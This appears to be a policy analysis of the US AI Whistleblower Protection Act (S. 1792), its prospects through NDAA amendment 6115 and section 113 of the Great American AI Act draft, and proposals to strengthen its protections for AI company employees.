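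Many Republicans resist AI regulation in general. At Hawley's September hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed the need to stay ahead of China. President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and prefers voluntary commitments. The Act would not set technical standards or limit what companies can build, so these positions are not objections to it. An employee who reports that a rival government could steal a model would arguably help the United States keep its lead.

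Competition from other AI bills is easier to document. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were working in mid-September 2026 on a bill to make AI companies demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions against harm. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. So Hawley, the whistleblower bill's only cosponsor on HELP, was working to advance a different bill.

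Some of the Act's supporters were doing the same. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition letter to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). The groups set out minimum demands for a federal AI law: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stronger rules. They wrote that whistleblower protections "deserve Congress's attention" but did not include them among these demands. The signers included Encode AI and Design It For Us, which had also signed the letter to Cassidy.

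That ranking is understandable, since protecting a person who reports a danger does not oblige a company to fix it. Its drawback is that regulators enforcing new standards would depend partly on accounts from insiders, similar to the "multiple whistleblower accounts" the coalition cited as a reason for the Senate to act.

### Grassley's other whistleblower bills

In April 2026 the Senate unanimously passed Grassley's bill for employees of federal contractors, using a fast procedure that any senator can block by objecting. That bill builds on existing protections, and its other lead sponsor, Gary Peters, sits on the committee in charge. The AI bill, S. 1792, would create a new right against almost every private employer, and neither Grassley nor Coons sits on HELP. The Senate could use the same procedure for it, but its broader scope gives more senators a reason to object.

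The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act is a closer match to S. 1792. It protects private-sector workers who report crimes such as price-fixing, and they file their complaints with the Secretary of Labor, as they would under S. 1792. Grassley and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, first proposed it in 2012. The Senate passed versions in 2013, 2015 and 2017, but the House let each one lapse. The Senate passed it again in October 2019, and the House passed it on December 8, 2020. Trump signed it on December 23, eleven days before that Congress ended.

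Grassley's antitrust whistleblower bill became law in the last weeks of a Congress, after eight years of attempts. The Senate had approved it more than a year earlier, so only the House still had to vote. The bill went through the Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law and which Grassley chaired when the Senate passed the 2015 and 2017 versions. But the Senate has not yet voted on S. 1792, and Grassley has to persuade another committee chair to act on it.

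## Attempts to pass the text inside larger bills

The Act's text could become law without a HELP Committee vote if Congress put it into another bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. That same month, Obernolte released a draft AI bill that contains a different version of the whistleblower protections and would block some state AI laws for three years. Neither attempt is known to have led to a vote on the whistleblower text.

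### Why sponsors use the defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades. A member who would vote against AI whistleblower protections as a standalone bill is unlikely to reject the whole defense bill to stop them. Text added to the NDAA also needs no separate markup or floor time.

Congress has passed both AI policy and whistleblower law in National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs) before. The fiscal 2013 NDAA protected employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, as Gitau and colleagues point out. The fiscal 2021 NDAA included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and new protections for private-sector workers who report money laundering. Those workers take retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, as workers would under S. 1792. The fiscal 2021 NDAA became law on January 1, 2021, two days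 before that Congress ended.

The Senate can add an amendment to the NDAA by a floor vote, but it holds few of these votes. Once it votes to end debate, its rules allow only amendments closely related to the bill. A rule on how nearly every private employer treats AI whistleblowers would probably not qualify in a defense bill.

The Senate adopts many amendments as part of a package, without voting on each one separately. The senators managing the bill, Armed Services chair Roger Wicker and senior Democrat Jack Reed, assemble the package from uncontroversial amendments. They normally ask the leaders of the committee that handles each subject for approval, and a single senator's objection can keep an amendment out.

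The last chance comes when House and Senate negotiators write the final text. A formal conference committee is supposed to stay within what at least one chamber has passed. In most recent years, however, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees have negotiated informally, which lets them include an amendment that neither chamber has voted on. At this stage too, they usually want approval from the committees that handle the subject.

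The NDAA therefore lets Grassley avoid a HELP markup, but Cassidy, the committee's chair, could probably still keep the text out of a negotiated package by withholding his approval. Asking for his approval would still be easier than asking for a markup, because he would only have to agree not to object.

### Amendment 6115

Grassley and Coons filed amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA, on June 24, 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment's protections are "nearly identical" to those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, meaning senators could call it up later but had not yet debated it.

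The amendment was one of 541 listed in the Congressional Record (2026) for that day, numbered 6020 to 6560. Only Grassley and Coons put their names to it, although the Act has five other Senate sponsors. An amendment that Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, filed the same day had 20 cosponsors, including Schatz, Hawley, Slotkin and Coons. Managers can accept an amendment with few sponsors, but a short list of names gives them little reason to favour it over hundreds of others.

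Cassidy filed at least six amendments to the NDAA, one of them with Coons, so he evidently doesn't object to using the bill for his own proposals. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also filed an amendment on collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks", according to GovInfo. Banks sits on the Armed Services and HELP committees, which would make him a useful ally for Grassley.

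The House was ahead of the Senate. Its Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA on June 4 after heated debates about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the bill as H.R. 8800. Senate Democrats blocked the NDAA on July 14 over the same war, so a dispute unrelated to AI held up amendment 6115 and all the others.

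According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The Senate committee's bill almost certainly lacked the whistleblower text, since Grassley and Coons would otherwise have had no reason to file their amendment. The House version is not known to contain it either. In their August review of the federal proposals, Sayidali and colleagues discussed the Senate amendment but no House counterpart.

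The whistleblower protections could still pass as part of the NDAA despite slow progress in the Senate. Congress enacted the fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025 NDAAs from negotiated texts, even though the Senate never passed its own version of any of them. In each of the last five years, negotiators published the final text in the first ten days of December. If this year's final text leaves out the protections, they will effectively have no chance of passing in an NDAA until the next Congress.

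### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their proposal in June 2026 as a discussion draft, bill text published for comment before introduction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers safety rules for advanced AI, workforce training, cybersecurity and research. Section 113 contains the whistleblower protections.

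Much of section 113 repeats S. 1792 almost word for word, but it changes what a worker may report. It limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law or regulations, and drops AI security vulnerabilities and failures to respond to a danger. In their place, it protects any other lawful disclosure covered by two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees.

Those two paragraphs could make section 113 broader than S. 1792 in some respects. They cover a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and don't require the worker to believe that the employer responded badly. They also cover breaches of any law, whether or not AI is involved. But Congress wrote them for government employees, and a court might decide that they add little for a worker at a private company. Unlike S. 1792, they don't list dangers to national security separately, so an engineer who reports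 that a rival government could steal a model would have a clearer claim under S. 1792.

The rest of the draft also affects what section 113 protects, because it would create new federal rules that AI developers could violate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the largest models would need audits by licensed outside organizations. A company that misled the government in its report on an audit could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. An employee who exposed the deception to a regulator would be reporting a clear breach of federal law. But section 113 does not list auditors among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who told only the auditor could face the same problem as the researchers OpenAI fired in October.

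### The limit on state laws

Section 121 of the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It defines development as everything a developer does before release, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, and their general laws would remain in force. The limit on states and the audit requirement would both end after three years, but section 113 has no end date.

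California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most advanced models, would be obvious targets, although the parts that apply to released models might survive. New York's general whistleblower law should also survive. The fate of SB 53's whistleblower protections is less clear, because they are part of a law written for AI developers.

The draft's stated reason for the limit is that AI development affects the national economy and needs uniform federal oversight. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the audit reports and sue companies that break the audit rules. The limit is a milder version of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which Obernolte favoured.

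Many supporters of whistleblower protection would see the Great American AI Act as a bad trade because it pairs those protections with federal preemption, which overrides state law. Gitau and colleagues list a letter of December 2, 2025, in which a whistleblower coalition backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and opposed preemption. That autumn, House Republican leaders had tried to put preemption into the fiscal 2026 NDAA, then gave up after members of both parties objected. Hawley and Blackburn had also fought the 2025 moratorium, so to get whistleblower protections through the Great American AI Act, they would have to accept a limit they have opposed.

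The June text has no bill number, and Sayidali and colleagues still called it a draft on August 20. It is not known to have been introduced since. A member would have to introduce it, and its range of subjects would probably send it to several House committees. It is therefore more realistic as a starting point for negotiations in 2027 than as a way to pass the whistleblower text by January 3.

The Senate's autumn talks on a bill requiring AI companies to take reasonable precautions are not publicly known to include a whistleblower provision. Even without one, the bill would make S. 1792 more useful if both passed, because an employee who reported that a company had skipped the precautions would be reporting a violation of federal law.

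### How the three texts compare

The entries for S. 1792 and section 113 come from the bill text published by the U.S. Congress and from the draft. Those for amendment 6115 follow the description by Sayidali and colleagues.

| | S. 1792 | Amendment 6115 | Section 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and contractors | Same as S. 1792 |
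| What may be reported | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that expose state-of-the-art AI to theft | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Breaches of federal law involving AI; other disclosures covered by the federal employee statute |
| To whom | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act | Recipients inside and outside the company | Same as S. 1792 |
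| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Same as S. 1792 |
| Arbitration | No agreement can require it before a worker seeks relief | Bars agreements that require it in advance | Same as S. 1792 |

S. 1792 has covered current and former independent contractors since its introduction. Sayidali and colleagues write that the NDAA version strengthens the Act by extending protection to contractors, but three of them noted the existing coverage in their July analysis with Gitau. The NDAA version's advantage is that it is attached to a bill Congress is likely to pass.

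Unlike section 113, S. 1792 excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation, from its definition of an "artificial system". This exclusion would rarely matter to someone at an AI developer, but it could matter to an employer worried about claims over ordinary office software.

### Proposals to strengthen the Act

On July 15, 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps AI company insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published proposals to amend the Act. Gitau and colleagues, who wrote the proposals, support the current bill but want Congress to close its gaps. They do not estimate how many votes each change might lose.

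One of the cheapest changes would be to add equity to the definition of back pay. Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year. If such an engineer lost a year's pay, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity included and about $480,000 to $620,000 without it. The change would settle a question that could otherwise take years in court, and it would cost little to employers that don't pay staff in shares.

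The proposals would protect workers who refuse orders they reasonably believe would break the law, or who help someone else make a report. Federal employees already have both protections. Section 113 of Obernolte's draft refers to the paragraph that contains them, so he has already accepted similar language.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the requirement that a danger involve a failure "to appropriately respond". A worker could then report a serious danger without judging how the company had handled it. Employers might object that workers could go to regulators about problems the company was already fixing. The change is probably still worth that risk because it would remove the bill's least predictable phrase.

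Another proposal, modelled on a California law, would presume retaliation if an employer punished a worker within 90 days of a report. This would add little at the start of a case, because investigators normally treat close timing as enough to suggest a link. It could also encourage an employee who expects to be fired to file a weak report first. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to protect a worker's job while a case continues. The airline procedure that S. 1792 adopts already allows the Labor Department to order reinstatement early, so the main gain would be speed.

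The proposals would cover anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system from a company under a written agreement. This would protect an unpaid outside evaluator who finds that a developer has misreported test results. Congress closed a similar gap in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to subsidiaries. By then, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary.

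The evaluator proposal is one of the strongest candidates for inclusion because it would affect few employers and fill a large gap. But it would protect only evaluators, not the employees who talk to them. To protect those employees directly, Congress would also have to add evaluators to the list of people who can receive a report.

Gitau and colleagues would ban confidentiality agreements that could discourage a protected report, even if the company never enforced them. Their model is an SEC rule that the agency used in a record number of cases in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The ban would address the problem that OpenAI staff raised in 2024 more directly than anything now in the Act. But the SEC can enforce its rule without a whistleblower's complaint, while S. 1792 depends on complaints from workers, so such a ban would also need an enforcer. It would also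 force many employers to rewrite contracts, which would make it harder for Grassley to assure fellow Republicans that the bill leaves nondisclosure agreements intact.

The proposals would protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law. This would help an engineer who discovers a breach of SB 53, but it would also involve the Act in the dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws. The bill could then lose the support of Obernolte, its lead House sponsor.

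Many AI researchers need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose that the Department of Homeland Security grant work permits and a stay of removal, for up to two years at a time, to whistleblowers who risk losing their visas through retaliation. That would be hard to pass in a Republican Congress. They also propose a smaller change, which would add threats to a worker's immigration status to the list of banned forms of retaliation. This would give workers less security but would create no new immigration benefit for opponents to attack.

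Under the proposal, an organization could be fined up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Fines this large might deter a rich AI developer that could easily afford double back pay. But the Act applies to almost every employer, so a retailer with $100 billion in revenue could face a $1 billion fine for one dismissal. Limiting the fine to large AI developers would remove much of that objection.

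Gitau and colleagues also propose prison terms of up to one year for individuals who deliberately retaliate, and up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. The Act is mainly meant to protect reports of such dangers, so the higher penalty would apply in many of its most important cases. Criminal penalties would probably lose more Republican votes than they were worth, and the prospect of a trial could make companies less willing to settle.

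The last proposal would protect workers who go to the press or the public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. It would exclude classified information. It would be the most useful change for someone in Kokotajlo's position, but companies would have strong grounds to oppose it because public disclosure can expose trade secrets, and courts can't undo that. A narrower version that covered only imminent dangers, and only after a report to a regulator, would have a better chance.
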